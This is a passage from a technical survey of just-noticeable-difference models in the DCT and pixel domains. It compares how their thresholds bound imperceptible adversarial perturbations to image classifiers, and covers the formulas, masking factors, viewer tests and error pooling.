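At the two lowest strengths, however, a (0,1) or (0,3) mask made the same pattern easier to detect, lowering its threshold well below the unmasked value. Vision scientists call this the dipper effect. Watson and colleagues left those results out of the fit because they believed the effect needs two regular gratings, whereas coefficients in a natural image can vary from block to block like noise. As a result, neither formula lowers a threshold below its base value. That could be a mistake for a perturbation that reinforces a faint regular pattern,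 such as the weave of a cloth.

### Sorting blocks into plain, edge and texture types

Watson's rule treats a large coefficient the same whether it comes from grass or from the outline of a roof. A coefficient's pattern covers the whole block, so a change that the rule allows because of the roof's edge also spreads into the sky beside it. Tan and Gan (2015), in *Computational Models for Just-Noticeable Differences*, add that edges are simpler than textures, that viewers know what an edge should look like, and that eyes are especially sensitive near edges.

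Several models of the 2000s therefore classify each block before they estimate masking. Zhang, Lin and Xue (2003), in *A new DCT-based just-noticeable distortion estimator for images*, compared existing models and proposed their own. They published an improved version in 2005, which Wang, Feng and colleagues use in their image-specific attack. The attack paper describes it as a product of contrast sensitivity and contrast masking. In Tan and Gan's account, the threshold has four factors:

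$$T_{k,b}=t_k\times e_{\text{lum}}\times e_{\text{block}}\times e_{\text{coef}} .$$

The luminance factor is 1 at mid-grey and rises towards both ends of the scale, to 3 for a black block and about 1.8 for a white one:

$$e_{\text{lum}}=\begin{cases}1+2\left(1-\dfrac{X_{0,b}}{1024}\right)^3 & X_{0,b}\le1024\\[2mm] 1+0.8\left(\dfrac{X_{0,b}}{1024}-1\right)^2 & X_{0,b}>1024.\end{cases}$$

To classify a block, the model divides the 63 remaining coefficients into low, middle and high frequencies and adds up the absolute values in each group, giving $L$, $M$ and $H$. The sum $M+H$ measures the block's fine detail. If it is at most 125, the block is plain. Otherwise the model tests for an edge by checking whether coarse patterns dominate. It averages the absolute values in each group, giving $\bar L$, $\bar M$ and $\bar H$, and computes the ratios $(\bar L+\bar M)/\bar H$ and $\bar L/\bar M$. The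 block is an edge if the larger ratio is at least 7 and the smaller at least 5, or if the first ratio is at least 16. Blocks that fail this test are plain if $M+H$ is at most 290 and texture if it is higher. When $M+H$ exceeds 900, the limits of 7 and 5 drop to 0.7 and 0.5, so a block with this much detail is texture only if its finer patterns clearly outweigh the coarse ones.

The third factor accounts for masking between different frequencies and depends on the block type. It is 1 for a plain block. For an edge block, it is 1.25 if $L+M$ exceeds 400 and 1.125 otherwise. For a texture block, it is $1+(M+H-290)/1208$, so it grows with the amount of detail.

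The last factor is Watson's rule with a gentler exponent:

$$e_{\text{coef}}=\max\left[1,\left(\frac{|X_{k,b}|}{t_k\,e_{\text{lum}}}\right)^{0.36}\right].$$

In edge blocks, the model sets this factor to 1 for low and middle frequencies, so that a strong edge does not allow large changes around it. Höntsch and Karam used the exponent 0.36 in an image coder in 2000. Karam later co-wrote the paper on the universal attack with fixed thresholds.

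*Spatio-Temporal Just Noticeable Distortion Profile for Grey Scale Image/Video in DCT Domain* (Wei and Ngan, 2009) classifies blocks from their pixels instead. An edge detector marks the edge pixels in each block. A block with up to six edge pixels out of 64 is plain, one with seven to 12 is an edge block, and one with more is texture. In texture blocks, the model multiplies the threshold by 2.25 for coarse patterns ($k_1^2+k_2^2\le16$) and by 1.25 for finer ones. Masking by the coefficient itself again uses the exponent 0.36, but it can't raise a threshold more than fourfold and doesn't apply to coarse patterns in plain and edge blocks. The luminance factor is 1 for average grey levels between 60 and 170, and rises to 1.4 for black and 1.2 for white. Wei and Ngan used a viewing experiment to set the parameters of an earlier still-image version, described in *Spatial just noticeable distortion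 profile for image in DCT domain* (2008).

The next table applies each set of adjustments to the coefficient from the worked example, with a base threshold of 8, a DC coefficient of 1600 and a value of 100. The models also differ in their base thresholds, but the table uses 8 for all of them to isolate the effect of masking.

| Model | Situation | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---:|
| Watson | any block | 51 |
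| Zhang, Lin and Xue | plain block | 23 |
| Zhang, Lin and Xue | edge block with $L+M>400$, low or middle frequency | 13 |
| Zhang, Lin and Xue | texture block with $M+H=900$ | 35 |
| Wei and Ngan | plain or edge block, coarse pattern | 9 |
| Wei and Ngan | plain or edge block, finer pattern | 21 |
| Wei and Ngan | texture block, coarse pattern | 47 |
| Wei and Ngan | texture block, finer pattern | 26 |

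The estimates for this coefficient range from 9 to 51. The changes made by an attack that stays "within one JND" can therefore differ greatly in size, depending on the JND model it uses.

### Disagreement about dark blocks

The models differ in whether darkness raises or lowers a threshold. For a block with an average grey level of 50, Watson's formula multiplies the base threshold by 0.54, Wei and Ngan's by 1.07, and Zhang, Lin and Xue's by 1.45.

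Part of the explanation is the way monitors convert grey levels into light. Watson's basic formula treats luminance as proportional to grey level. On a typical monitor, luminance grows roughly as the grey level $g$ raised to a power $\gamma$ of about 2.2, so one step near black adds far less light than one step near white. If the threshold in luminance grows as $L^{0.649}$ and $L$ grows as $g^{\gamma}$, the threshold in grey levels grows as

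$$\frac{g^{\,0.649\gamma}}{g^{\,\gamma-1}}=g^{\,1-0.351\gamma},$$

because the light added by one grey level grows as $g^{\gamma-1}$. With $\gamma=1$ the exponent is Watson's 0.649. With $\gamma=2.2$ it is only 0.23, and the multiplier for the dark block becomes 0.81 instead of 0.54. Room light reflected from the screen raises the threshold further in dark areas, because it keeps the background bright while the steps remain small. Jia (2005), in *Just Noticeable Distortion Model and Its Application in Image Processing*, links the constants in Zhang, Lin and Xue's factor to these two influences, the display's gamma and background illumination.

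Watson also proposed correcting for gamma by multiplying the exponent 0.649 by $\gamma$. This accounts for the luminance of the background but not for the smaller luminance steps between dark pixel values, and it would lower the threshold of a dark block even more. The later models are more plausible on this point for ordinary monitors.

### Tests with viewers

Jia tested whether these adjustments let an image carry more noise without looking worse. He moved every coefficient of ten greyscale pictures up or down at random by exactly its estimated threshold. He used thresholds from three models: one by Zhang, Lin and Xue; his own revision of that model; and one with contrast sensitivity but no masking. Six people rated each noisy picture against its original, side by side, on a scale from −3 to 3.

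The average scores for all three models were close to zero, the score for no difference. Jia's version added about 1.9 times as much noise energy as the model without masking, at similar visual quality, which is the main argument for adapting thresholds to the image. The Zhang model added about as much noise as Jia's but scored 0.33 points lower than the model without masking. Jia blamed excessive masking at low and middle frequencies in blocks without texture. His revision therefore turns off the coefficient's own masking at those frequencies in plain blocks too, whereas the Zhang model leaves it on. With six viewers, three of whom worked in image processing, the test could easily have missed small differences in visibility.

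Wu, Shi and Lin (2019), in *A Survey of Visual Just Noticeable Difference Estimation*, ran a larger comparison with 26 viewers. They distributed the same total amount of noise over one picture according to five models, and asked the viewers how much better the original looked, from 0 for indistinguishable to 3 for far better. Of the two DCT models, Wei and Ngan's scored 0.76 and a 2008 model by Zhang, Lin and Xue scored 1.01. Two older models that work on pixels did worse, with 1.13 and 1.38, but a newer pixel model by the same research group scored 0.34. The noise placed according to the DCT models was most obvious around sharp changes in brightness, especially lettering.

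A single picture is weak evidence for a ranking, and the group was testing its own model. The group also added the noise to pixels, while an attack in the DCT domain changes coefficients. But if the thresholds at edges are too high, we would expect the trouble around lettering.

### Where the estimates go wrong

Contrast is a poor guide to masking when a pattern is regular. In their survey, Wu, Shi and Lin illustrate this with two pictures, one of evenly spaced slanted bars and one of random noise. The noise hides changes better, but a formula based on contrast predicts the opposite because the bars have more contrast. They explain that the visual system predicts regular structure and therefore notices departures from it, whereas it can't predict noise.

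Wang, Yu and colleagues (2020) report in *An improved DCT-based JND estimation model considering multiple masking effects* that models therefore tend to overestimate thresholds along contours and in orderly regions, and to underestimate them in disorderly ones. Their own DCT model adds a measure of disorder to the usual factors, which they fitted to an experiment with viewers. Wu, Lin and Shi (2014), in *Structural uncertainty based just noticeable difference estimation*, agree that thresholds are underestimated in disorderly texture but consider existing estimates effective for smooth areas and edges. The two papers may refer to different models, since some models suppress masking at edges and others don't.

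Underestimating the thresholds in gravel or foliage limits an attack to a weaker perturbation than the texture could hide. Overestimating them along a contour or in brickwork permits changes that people can see, even when every coefficient stays within its limit.

Another weakness of most DCT models is that they estimate masking from one block alone, as Wu, Shi and Lin point out, whereas people see a block together with its surroundings. A block is eight pixels wide, which is only about a quarter of a degree at Deng and Karam's viewing distance. These models give a plain block in a thicket the same thresholds as a plain block in open sky if their coefficients match. A 2002 model by Höntsch and Karam, which Tan and Gan describe, is an exception. It averages each coefficient's size over the blocks within about two degrees, roughly the area that a viewer sees sharply at one time.

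### Recent models

DCT models have kept the multiplicative form and gained more factors. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *JND-Guided Lightweight Neural Pre-Filter for Perceptual Image Coding*, write the threshold as

$$J_T=s\cdot J_{\text{CSF}}\cdot J_{\text{LA}}\cdot J_{\text{CM}}\cdot J_{\text{SA}} .$$

Here $s$ adjusts for the summation of many small changes, $J_{\text{CSF}}$ comes from the contrast sensitivity function, and $J_{\text{LA}}$ and $J_{\text{CM}}$ stand for luminance and contrast masking. The last term accounts for saliency, or how strongly a region attracts attention, because people are more sensitive to changes in the places they attend to.

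The paper compares four DCT models, including Wei and Ngan's, as guides for filters that remove unnoticeable detail before compression. It scores them by the saving in file size at equal quality. Models with more factors did not reliably save more. A model without contrast masking came first on one of four collections of images and video and tied for first on another, while the model with every factor came first on only one. The best savings ranged from 0.8% to 3.0%. The paper measured quality with software metrics, and the filters differed as well as the thresholds, so the results are weak evidence of which model best predicts human vision.

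Wu, He and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the output of one of these filters. Part of the training penalises the network for weakening low-frequency coefficients or strengthening high-frequency ones. The network processes an image in 0.43 seconds, while two of the hand-designed methods take about 20 and 70 seconds on the same processor. But it outputs a filtered image, not a threshold for each coefficient, so an attacker could not use its output to limit a perturbation.

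Hand-designed formulas also assume the statistics of natural photographs. *DDJND* (Wang, Li and Xie, 2025) argues that this assumption can fail for screenshots, which are full of straight lines and sharp edges, for AI-generated pictures with broken textures or inconsistent lighting, and for users' own photographs, which vary widely in quality. Its neural network has one branch for pixels and another for 8×8 DCT blocks, and during training the branches learn from each other as well as from reference maps. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (2026) moves further from human vision. Its method learns how much distortion a neural network's internal features can tolerate before the network performs its task worse.

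DDJND uses frequency information but outputs a map with one value per pixel. An attack that limits each DCT coefficient separately needs thresholds in coefficient units, which the older product formulas give directly.

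## How pixel-by-pixel JND maps differ from frequency thresholds

A spatial JND map gives every pixel its own limit, in grey levels. Wang, Feng and colleagues built one attack that uses such a map and another that uses frequency thresholds. The spatial attack requires $|x^*_i-x_i|\le \mathrm{JND}_i$ at each pixel $i$, so the ordinary max-norm bound is the special case in which the map has the same value everywhere.

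### Building a spatial map

Many pixel-by-pixel JND maps start from a model that Chou and Li published in 1995. *A JND-Based Pixel-Domain Algorithm and Hardware Architecture for Perceptual Image Coding* (Wang, Tran and colleagues, 2019) restates the model in full and adapts it for an image coder that keeps the error at every pixel within that pixel's limit.

The model first estimates the background level $B$ around a pixel. This is a weighted average of the 24 surrounding pixels in a 5×5 window, in which the eight nearest count double. The background determines the first part of the limit, called luminance adaptation (another name for luminance masking):

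$$LA=\begin{cases}17\left(1-\sqrt{B/127}\right)+3 & B\le127\\[1mm] \dfrac{3}{128}(B-127)+3 & B>127.\end{cases}$$

The resulting threshold is 20 grey levels on black, 3 at mid-grey and 6 on white. The survey by Wu, Shi and Lin illustrates the threshold on black with a patch in the middle of a black screen. Viewers can't see the patch when it is 5 levels brighter than its surroundings and can hardly see it at 15, but most see it easily at 30.

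Wang, Feng and colleagues print this formula without the "+3" in the dark branch. So do the survey and *Enhanced Just Noticeable Difference Model for Images with Pattern Complexity*, by Wu, Li and colleagues. Without the 3, the limit would be zero in a plain area at level 127 and then jump to 3 at level 128. Chou and Li's version, as Wang, Tran and colleagues give it, has no such jump, so the omission is probably a copying error.

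Even with the correction, the pixel formula allows much larger changes in dark areas, relative to mid-grey, than the DCT models do. At a grey level of 50, its limit is 9.3 levels, or 3.1 times its mid-grey limit. The DCT models' thresholds at the same brightness are between 0.54 and 1.45 times their mid-grey values.

The second part of the limit is texture masking. Four filters measure how much the brightness changes across the pixel, one each for the vertical, horizontal and two diagonal directions. One of them compares the row above the pixel with the row below. Let $u_j$ and $v_j$ be the values in those two rows, $j$ columns to the right of the pixel (or to the left if $j$ is negative). The response is

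$$\frac{(u_{-2}-v_{-2})+3(u_{-1}-v_{-1})+8(u_0-v_0)+3(u_1-v_1)+(u_2-v_2)}{16}.$$

The weights add up to 16, so a straight boundary between a region of level 100 and one of level 150 gives a response of 50. Let $G$ be the largest of the four responses, ignoring signs. Then

$$TM=0.115\,G\,w .$$

Wu, Shi and Lin give the factor 0.115, which comes from a fit to measured thresholds. Yang and colleagues added the weight $w$ in 2005. It is 0.1 on edges that an edge detector finds and 1 elsewhere, which protects clean outlines.

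Wang, Feng and colleagues give a shorter formula that omits the 0.115 and uses the edge map itself in place of $w$. An edge map normally has the value 1 on edges and 0 elsewhere. Taken literally, their formula would allow the largest changes on outlines and ignore texture everywhere else, which is the opposite of what they intended. The formula is probably shorthand for the version by Yang and colleagues.

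The last step combines the two parts:

$$\mathrm{JND}=TM+LA-0.3\min(TM,LA).$$

Yang and colleagues reasoned that two kinds of masking together hide more than either does alone but less than the sum of the two, so they subtracted a term for the overlap. If the coefficient were 1 instead of 0.3, the formula would give the larger of the two values, which is Chou and Li's original rule.

Take a pixel with a background of 64 in a textured area, with a brightness difference of 87 levels across it. The texture term is $0.115\times87\approx10$, and

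$$LA=17\left(1-\sqrt{64/127}\right)+3\approx7.9,\qquad \mathrm{JND}\approx10+7.9-0.3\times7.9\approx15.6 .$$

The pixel may change by about 15.6 grey levels in either direction; without the "+3", the limit would be 13.5. If the same difference came from a clean edge with $w=0.1$, the texture term would be 1 and the limit would be 8.6, slightly more than the 7.9 for a plain area of the same brightness. Wang, Feng and colleagues compute the map from a greyscale copy of the image and use the same values for red, green and blue.

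### The same amplitude in different patterns

A pixel-by-pixel JND map limits how much each pixel's value can change, regardless of the pattern the changes form. Wu, Shi and Lin see pixel models' inability to use the contrast sensitivity function as a weakness.

The effect is large even in the simplest case, a plain area at mid-grey. The texture term is zero there, and the map allows 3 grey levels. Suppose an attacker adds a single DCT pattern whose largest pixel change is exactly 3 levels. To compare it with the frequency threshold, we need the largest pixel change that a pattern causes when its coefficient changes by the threshold amount $t$:

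$$p=t\,a(k_1)\,a(k_2)\,\max_{n}\left|\cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)k_1}{16}\right|\,\max_{n}\left|\cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)k_2}{16}\right| .$$

The next table uses the thresholds of Deng and Karam at $\lambda=1$.

| Pattern | Threshold $t$ (coefficient units) | Largest pixel change at threshold, $p$ (grey levels) | 3-level pattern as a multiple of its threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (0,1) | 12.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| (1,3) | 3.2 | 0.76 | 3.9 |
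| (4,4) | 8.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| (7,7) | 34.4 | 8.3 | 0.36 |

All four patterns satisfy the pixel map equally well, but by the frequency model, (1,3) is almost four times its threshold and (7,7) is about a third of its own. Keeping (1,3) at its threshold would require a pixel limit of 0.76 levels, which would allow less than a tenth of the change in (7,7) that viewers should tolerate. The doubtful factor of 2 in Deng and Karam's conversion affects every threshold equally, so it doesn't change the elevenfold difference between the two patterns.

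Attacks that follow the sign of the gradient usually push every pixel to its limit, which can make the excess even larger. If each pixel moves by 3 levels, up or down to match the sign of the pattern (1,3), that coefficient changes by 19.7, about six times its threshold.

Viewing distance also affects the two models differently. In Chou and Li's model, the constants grow as the viewer moves away, so every limit rises. The frequency formula can lower the threshold for a coarse pattern such as (0,1) while raising those for fine ones. A map with one number per pixel can't represent both effects.

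In the survey's single-image test, noise shaped by the two older pixel models was visible in smooth regions. This fits the argument about frequency, but the test didn't isolate the cause, and the models may instead set their limits too high there.

### Where pixel maps are better

Pixel maps can limit changes by location more precisely than DCT thresholds can. In an 8×8 block that is half sky and half leaves, a pixel map can allow changes of 15 levels in the leaves and 3 in the sky. Each DCT coefficient affects the whole block, so thresholds that rise because of the leaves also permit larger changes in the sky. Confining a perturbation to the leaves requires many coefficients to change together in the right proportions, and separate limits on each coefficient don't enforce this.

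DCT thresholds that depend on the image can change abruptly from one block to the next, and so can the perturbation, which may leave faint seams every eight pixels. The thresholds also depend on where the block grid falls. Cropping three columns from the left of a photograph changes which pixels are in each block, and so changes the thresholds. A pixel-by-pixel map has no grid, so its values move with the picture, except near the borders.

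Frequency content also only partly predicts masking. Wang, Tran and colleagues cite a finding by Eckert and Bradley that a texture can hide about three times as much compression noise as simple edges with a similar spectrum. The two are hard to distinguish using only the sizes of the coefficients, whereas an edge detector working on pixels can follow an outline through the middle of a block. Wei and Ngan's DCT model gains this advantage by using edge pixels to classify blocks.

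Newer pixel models can also separate regular texture from disorder. Wu, Li and colleagues count how many different edge directions, in steps of 12 degrees, occur in the 3×3 pixels around each point. If $C$ is the local contrast and $n$ the number of directions, their estimate of masking by the pattern is

$$M=\log_2(1+C)\times\frac{0.8\,n^{2.7}}{n^2+0.01}.$$

For a contrast of 30 grey levels, the limit $M$ is 6.4 levels with two directions and 13.9 with six. Evenly spaced bars therefore get a much lower limit than gravel of the same contrast. $M$ replaces the texture term whenever $M$ exceeds the estimate from contrast alone.

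Even so, these maps describe only the image that hides the change, so the change could still be a regular pattern. Faint stripes across the gravel would satisfy the map as easily as random specks of the same strength.

### Why neither bound converts exactly into the other

The DCT is reversible, so it might seem possible to translate a set of frequency limits into pixel limits without losing anything. It works for any single perturbation but not for the limits. An imaginary image with two pixels is enough to show why. Let the pixels change by $d_1$ and $d_2$, and define two coefficients

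$$S=\frac{d_1+d_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad D=\frac{d_1-d_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

$S$ measures the change that the pixels share, and $D$ measures how much their changes differ. Suppose viewers are more sensitive to shared changes, so the limits are 0.5 for $S$ and 2 for $D$. The largest possible change to one pixel is then $(0.5+2)/\sqrt2\approx1.77$. A pixel map that allows every perturbation within these limits must set each pixel's limit to at least 1.77. But that map also allows both pixels to rise by 1.77, which makes $S=2.5$, five times its limit.

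A stricter map avoids this problem but rules out harmless changes. Equal pixel limits can be no higher than 0.35 if they are to guarantee that $S$ stays within 0.5. These limits also keep the contrast $D$ within 0.5, a quarter of what viewers would tolerate.

On a graph of $d_1$ against $d_2$, the pixel limits form a rectangle with sides along the axes, whereas the coefficient limits form a rectangle turned by 45 degrees, so neither set of limits can replace the other. In a real block, the same mismatch occurs in 64 dimensions. An attacker could require a perturbation to satisfy both sets of limits, which would control its position and its individual frequencies but leave a smaller set of perturbations to choose from.

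### Models that use both kinds of information

The DDJND network combines pixel and DCT information during training, with a branch for each. *Towards Top-Down Just Noticeable Difference Estimation of Natural Images* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combines them without a formula for masking. The method cuts the image into small patches and applies the Karhunen–Loève transform, which resembles the DCT but derives its patterns from the image. These patterns are ordered by importance, from broad structure to fine detail.

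Jiang and colleagues then rebuild the image from the most important patterns, leaving out as many of the others as they can before the loss becomes visible. In one example with 64 patterns, the first 16 produced an image that looked almost the same as the original. They use data from viewing experiments on 500 images to predict the cut-off point for a new image. The difference between the original and the rebuilt image is the JND map.

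This map reflects frequency because it is built from detail whose removal viewers don't notice. But it records only the size of the change at each pixel, so a perturbation with the same sizes and different signs could form a coarser pattern that people do notice.

In *SG-JND*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) object that pixel and frequency models both process each element separately, which may limit their accuracy for a whole image. Their neural network compares an original with increasingly compressed copies and predicts the first one that looks different. On 50 photographs, each with 100 levels of JPEG compression, its average error was 4.26 levels. Because the network outputs a single compression level for the whole image, it could not limit a perturbation at particular pixels or frequencies.

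### Pixel maps in image watermarking

Watermarking software also needs to hide a signal in a picture, and some recent systems use spatial JND maps to do it. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages*, describe a system from Meta that hides a 32-bit message in an image and can find it again even if only part of the image carries the mark. One neural network produces a signal $\delta_i$ between −1 and 1 for each colour value, and the system adds it in proportion to the map:

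$$x^{\text{marked}}_i=x_i+2\,\mathrm{JND}_i\,\delta_i .$$

The factor of 2 lets the mark reach twice the estimated threshold. The map follows Chou and Li, with the "+3" in both branches and a newer formula for contrast. The limit for blue is twice that for red or green because the eye is less sensitive to changes in blue.

Sander and colleagues first trained the system without any limit based on human vision, and the marks were plainly visible. Adding the map made the message slightly harder to recover, but further training with the map restored performance. In their tests with several messages per image, the typical pixel error fell from about 14 grey levels after the first stage to about 3 after the second. They also applied the map to three older watermarking methods for comparison.

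Some watermarks remained visible as repetitive patterns in large bright or textured areas, such as animal fur, where the map allows big changes. Sander and colleagues suspect that the map is partly responsible, because it depends on the original image but not on the watermark. They suggest using a more sophisticated model of human vision or penalising repetitive patterns during training.

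## What a bound on each coefficient guarantees about the whole image

The frequency constraint limits each DCT coefficient separately, but not how the changes combine. These limits cap the total squared error of a perturbation and the change at any single pixel, but they do not cap visibility, because a viewer sees all the changes at once.

### A box with unequal sides

A perturbation changes coefficient $k$ of one block by $\Delta_k$ and, as a result, pixel $i$ by $\delta_i$. The limits $|\Delta_k|\le s\cdot\mathrm{JND}_k$ form a 64-dimensional box centred on the original block. With Deng and Karam's thresholds at $s=1$, the box extends 34.4 units from its centre along the pattern (7,7) but only 3.2 along (1,3). The orthonormal DCT preserves lengths and angles, so the box keeps its shape in pixel space and is only rotated and possibly mirrored.

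It fits badly with the cube that a uniform pixel bound allows. If every pixel may change by $\varepsilon$, coefficient $k$ can change by at most

$$\varepsilon\sum_{n_1,n_2}|c(n_1,k_1)\,c(n_2,k_2)| .$$

If each pixel can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the coefficient for the flat pattern can change by at most $8\varepsilon$. *Feature Distillation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses $8\varepsilon$ as a limit for all 64 coefficients, but the exact maximum for (1,3) is $6.57\varepsilon$. A bound of 10 grey levels therefore lets that coefficient change by 65.7, about 21 times its threshold of 3.16. The cube of allowed pixel changes can fit inside the one-JND box only if $\varepsilon$ is at most $3.16/6.57=0.48$. That is less than one grey level, so an 8-bit image could not change at all.

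Classifiers also respond differently to the two kinds of limit. *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces* (2020) trained two classifiers on perturbed versions of the small images in CIFAR-10, one with a max-norm limit on pixels and the other with a max-norm limit on DCT coefficients. Each was very weak against the kind of attack it was not trained on. The "JPEG" attack in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) also uses a max-norm limit in frequency space, and its distortions look clearly different from those of pixel-norm attacks.

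### Limits on squared error and on single pixels

Since the DCT preserves the sum of squares, the coefficient limits carry over directly to the mean squared error (MSE) of the pixels:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{64}\sum_i\delta_i^2=\frac{1}{64}\sum_k\Delta_k^2\;\le\;\frac{s^2}{64}\sum_k\mathrm{JND}_k^2 .$$

The squares of the 64 thresholds add up to about 8,858. At one JND the mean squared error is therefore at most 138.4, and its square root, the root-mean-square (RMS) change, is at most 11.8 grey levels. Engineers usually convert this error into a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, where a higher value means a smaller error:

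$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}} .$$

A single pixel gets the contributions of all 64 patterns, and an attacker can choose their signs so that they all push the same way there:

$$|\delta(n_1,n_2)|\;\le\;s\sum_{k_1,k_2}\mathrm{JND}_{k_1,k_2}\,|c(n_1,k_1)\,c(n_2,k_2)| .$$

At one JND this gives about 75 grey levels for any pixel inside the block's outer border, and about 50 for the corner pixels.

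| Bound | Largest RMS change (grey levels) | Lowest PSNR (dB) | Largest change to one pixel (grey levels) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uniform, 10 grey levels | 10.0 | 28.1 | 10 |
| Frequency thresholds, one JND | 11.8 | 26.7 | 75 |
| Frequency thresholds, two JNDs | 23.5 | 20.7 | 151 |

By squared error, then, the frequency bound guarantees less than the uniform bound, even at one JND. Deng and Karam's attack uses the two-JND limits. (If the doubtful factor of 2 in their conversion is a mistake, those limits are really one JND.)

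Squared error is a poor guide to visibility, though, because it counts every frequency equally. The ten high-frequency coefficients account for about 58% of the permitted energy, with (7,7) alone accounting for 13%. The 44 middle coefficients account for 34%, and the ten low ones for 8%. So most of the extra error that the box allows is in fine patterns, where the eye is least sensitive.

A perturbation that changes one pixel by 75 levels is very unusual. It would put nearly two-thirds of the block's permitted energy into that pixel and change the other 63 by about 7 levels RMS. When many coefficients change with unrelated signs, the pixel changes follow a Gaussian distribution. *dct quantization noise in compressed images* derives this distribution for compression errors, and the pixel values of Deng and Karam's full-frequency perturbation also look roughly Gaussian. With this distribution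 and an RMS change of 11.8 levels, about 40% of pixels would change by more than 10 levels and about 1% by more than 30.

### Errors that are invisible alone and visible together

Error pooling is the combination of many small errors into one estimate of overall visibility. The usual formula comes from Watson (1993), in *DCT quantization matrices visually optimized for individual images*, the fuller account of his method for fitting JPEG to a picture. First he divides each error by its threshold $m_{k,b}$, adjusted for the brightness and content of block $b$, which gives the error in JNDs. Then he combines the errors over all blocks for each frequency, and finally over all frequencies:

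$$d_{k,b}=\frac{|\Delta_{k,b}|}{m_{k,b}},\qquad p_k=\Big(\sum_b d_{k,b}^{\,\beta_s}\Big)^{1/\beta_s},\qquad P=\Big(\sum_k p_k^{\,\beta_f}\Big)^{1/\beta_f}.$$

The exponents determine how strongly small errors add up. At 1, the formula adds the errors. At 2, it takes the square root of the sum of their squares. As the exponent approaches infinity, only the largest error counts, which is the rule implied by a separate limit on each coefficient. Watson uses 4 for pooling over blocks, and his shorter paper reports an experimental range of 3 to 4. He thinks the true exponent for frequencies is also close to 4, but sets it to infinity to simplify the calculation.

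Suppose every coefficient in one channel of a 224×224 image changes by exactly one JND. The image has 784 blocks, so pooling over them with an exponent of 4 gives $784^{1/4}\approx5.3$ JNDs for each frequency. Pooling over the 64 frequencies as well gives $5.3\times64^{1/4}\approx15$ JNDs.

| Exponent (same for blocks and frequencies) | Pooled error per frequency (JNDs) | Pooled error over all frequencies (JNDs) |
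|---|---:|---:|
| Infinite | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 15 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 37 |
| 2 | 28 | 224 |

A pooled error of 15 means that the attacker would have to divide the whole perturbation by 15 to bring it to the threshold. Its RMS change would then be at most 0.8 grey levels, with a PSNR of about 50 dB. If the bound limited $P$ itself instead, one coefficient could change by a full JND if the others did not change, but 50,176 coefficients changing together could each change by only a fifteenth of a JND.

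Watson's own calculations show the same gap. JPEG steps of twice the threshold keep each rounding error within one JND. But to keep each frequency's pooled error at one JND in a 256×256 photograph, he had to cut most steps to between 0.14 and 0.32 of that size. When he allowed a pooled error of four JNDs, nearly all the steps he lists were larger than twice the threshold.

Some evidence suggests that Watson's complete model, with masking and pooling, is useful in practice. In *Perceptual Optimization of DCT Color Quantization Matrices*, Watson (1994) reports a test with ten greyscale images. Images compressed with JPEG's customary quantization tables needed 39% more data to look identical to the originals than those compressed with his tables. But the test doesn't isolate the pooling rule, and there are reasons to suspect that the figures of 5.3 and 15 are too high and other reasons to suspect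 that they are too low.

These pooled errors may be too high because the thresholds already include some pooling. The patches in the experiment behind Deng and Karam's formula were as large as 32 of their blocks. If the fourth-root rule holds beyond that size, going from 32 blocks to 784 increases the pooled error by a factor of 2.2, and the pooled errors become 2.2 per frequency and 6.3 overall.

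Pooling also weakens with distance from the centre of gaze. In *Area summation in human vision at and above detection threshold*, Meese and Summers (2007) tested one of themselves with striped patterns of different sizes. Sensitivity rose with roughly the square root of the area at first, then with the fourth root, and hardly at all once the pattern was wider than about eight stripes. *Grid-texture mechanisms in human vision* found no such levelling-off when contrast was raised away from the centre to compensate for weaker peripheral vision. The limit therefore seems to come from the retina, and a viewer who looks around a picture can partly overcome it.

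Another result from Meese and Summers suggests that an exponent of 4 understates how strongly small errors add up. They kept the size of the pattern constant but filled in faint patches between its visible parts, which doubled the amount of contrast. Under the fourth-root rule, sensitivity should have risen by a factor of 1.19, but it rose by about 1.8. With six other observers, and the full pattern already present as a mask, the advantage grew to a factor of about 2 at high mask contrasts. Meese and Summers conclude that the visual system adds up signals across the whole region, along with the noise from each part of it. An attack that perturbs every block similarly fills in the gaps, but their pattern was a regular grating, and the changes in neighbouring blocks need not line up.

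The theory behind the formula is also less settled than the formula's wide use implies. Probability summation assumes that viewers detect the parts of a stimulus independently, but *Summation of perceptual cues in natural visual scenes* notes that researchers have seldom shown this. The same kind of formula also described that paper's ratings of clearly visible changes, where probabilities of detection are hard to apply. So it is better to treat 5.3 and 15 as rough estimates from a formula that fits many experiments. It is fairly certain, though, that limits on single coefficients can't guarantee that the combined change is invisible.

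### What perturbations do inside the box

All of these are worst cases, with every coefficient at its limit. If each coefficient instead took a uniformly random value within its limits, the expected squared error would be a third of the maximum, so the PSNR at one JND would be about 31.5 dB. The pooled error would fall less, to about 3.5 JNDs per frequency and 10 overall, because an exponent of 4 gives more weight to the largest errors.

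Deng and Karam plotted the values of their trained universal perturbation at individual frequencies. For coarse patterns such as (0,0) and (0,3), many values were exactly at the limits. At higher frequencies, fewer values were at the limits and more were near zero. They infer that the best low-frequency changes for the attack exceed the limits, while the best high-frequency changes more often fall within them. Since the high frequencies hold most of the permitted energy, the perturbation's total error should be well below the maximum. Most values of the pixel-bounded perturbation in their comparison were close to the 10-level limit, so its PSNR should be close to the guaranteed minimum.

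The frequencies an attack favours also depend on the images. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) measured how strongly classifiers reacted to each frequency in a perturbation. Ordinary classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 reacted most to high frequencies, while those trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, reacted most to low and middle ones. Although these attacks used pixel bounds, the ImageNet result fits Deng and Karam's histograms, since the frequencies where large changes would help an attack most are those with the tightest thresholds.

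Attack algorithms can also exceed the frequency limits unintentionally. Maiya and colleagues note that taking the sign of the gradient, as many attacks do at every step, spreads low-frequency changes into higher frequencies, even if the attacker has already removed those higher frequencies from the gradient. The attacker therefore has to apply the limits to the coefficients after the sign step.

### Clipping and rounding

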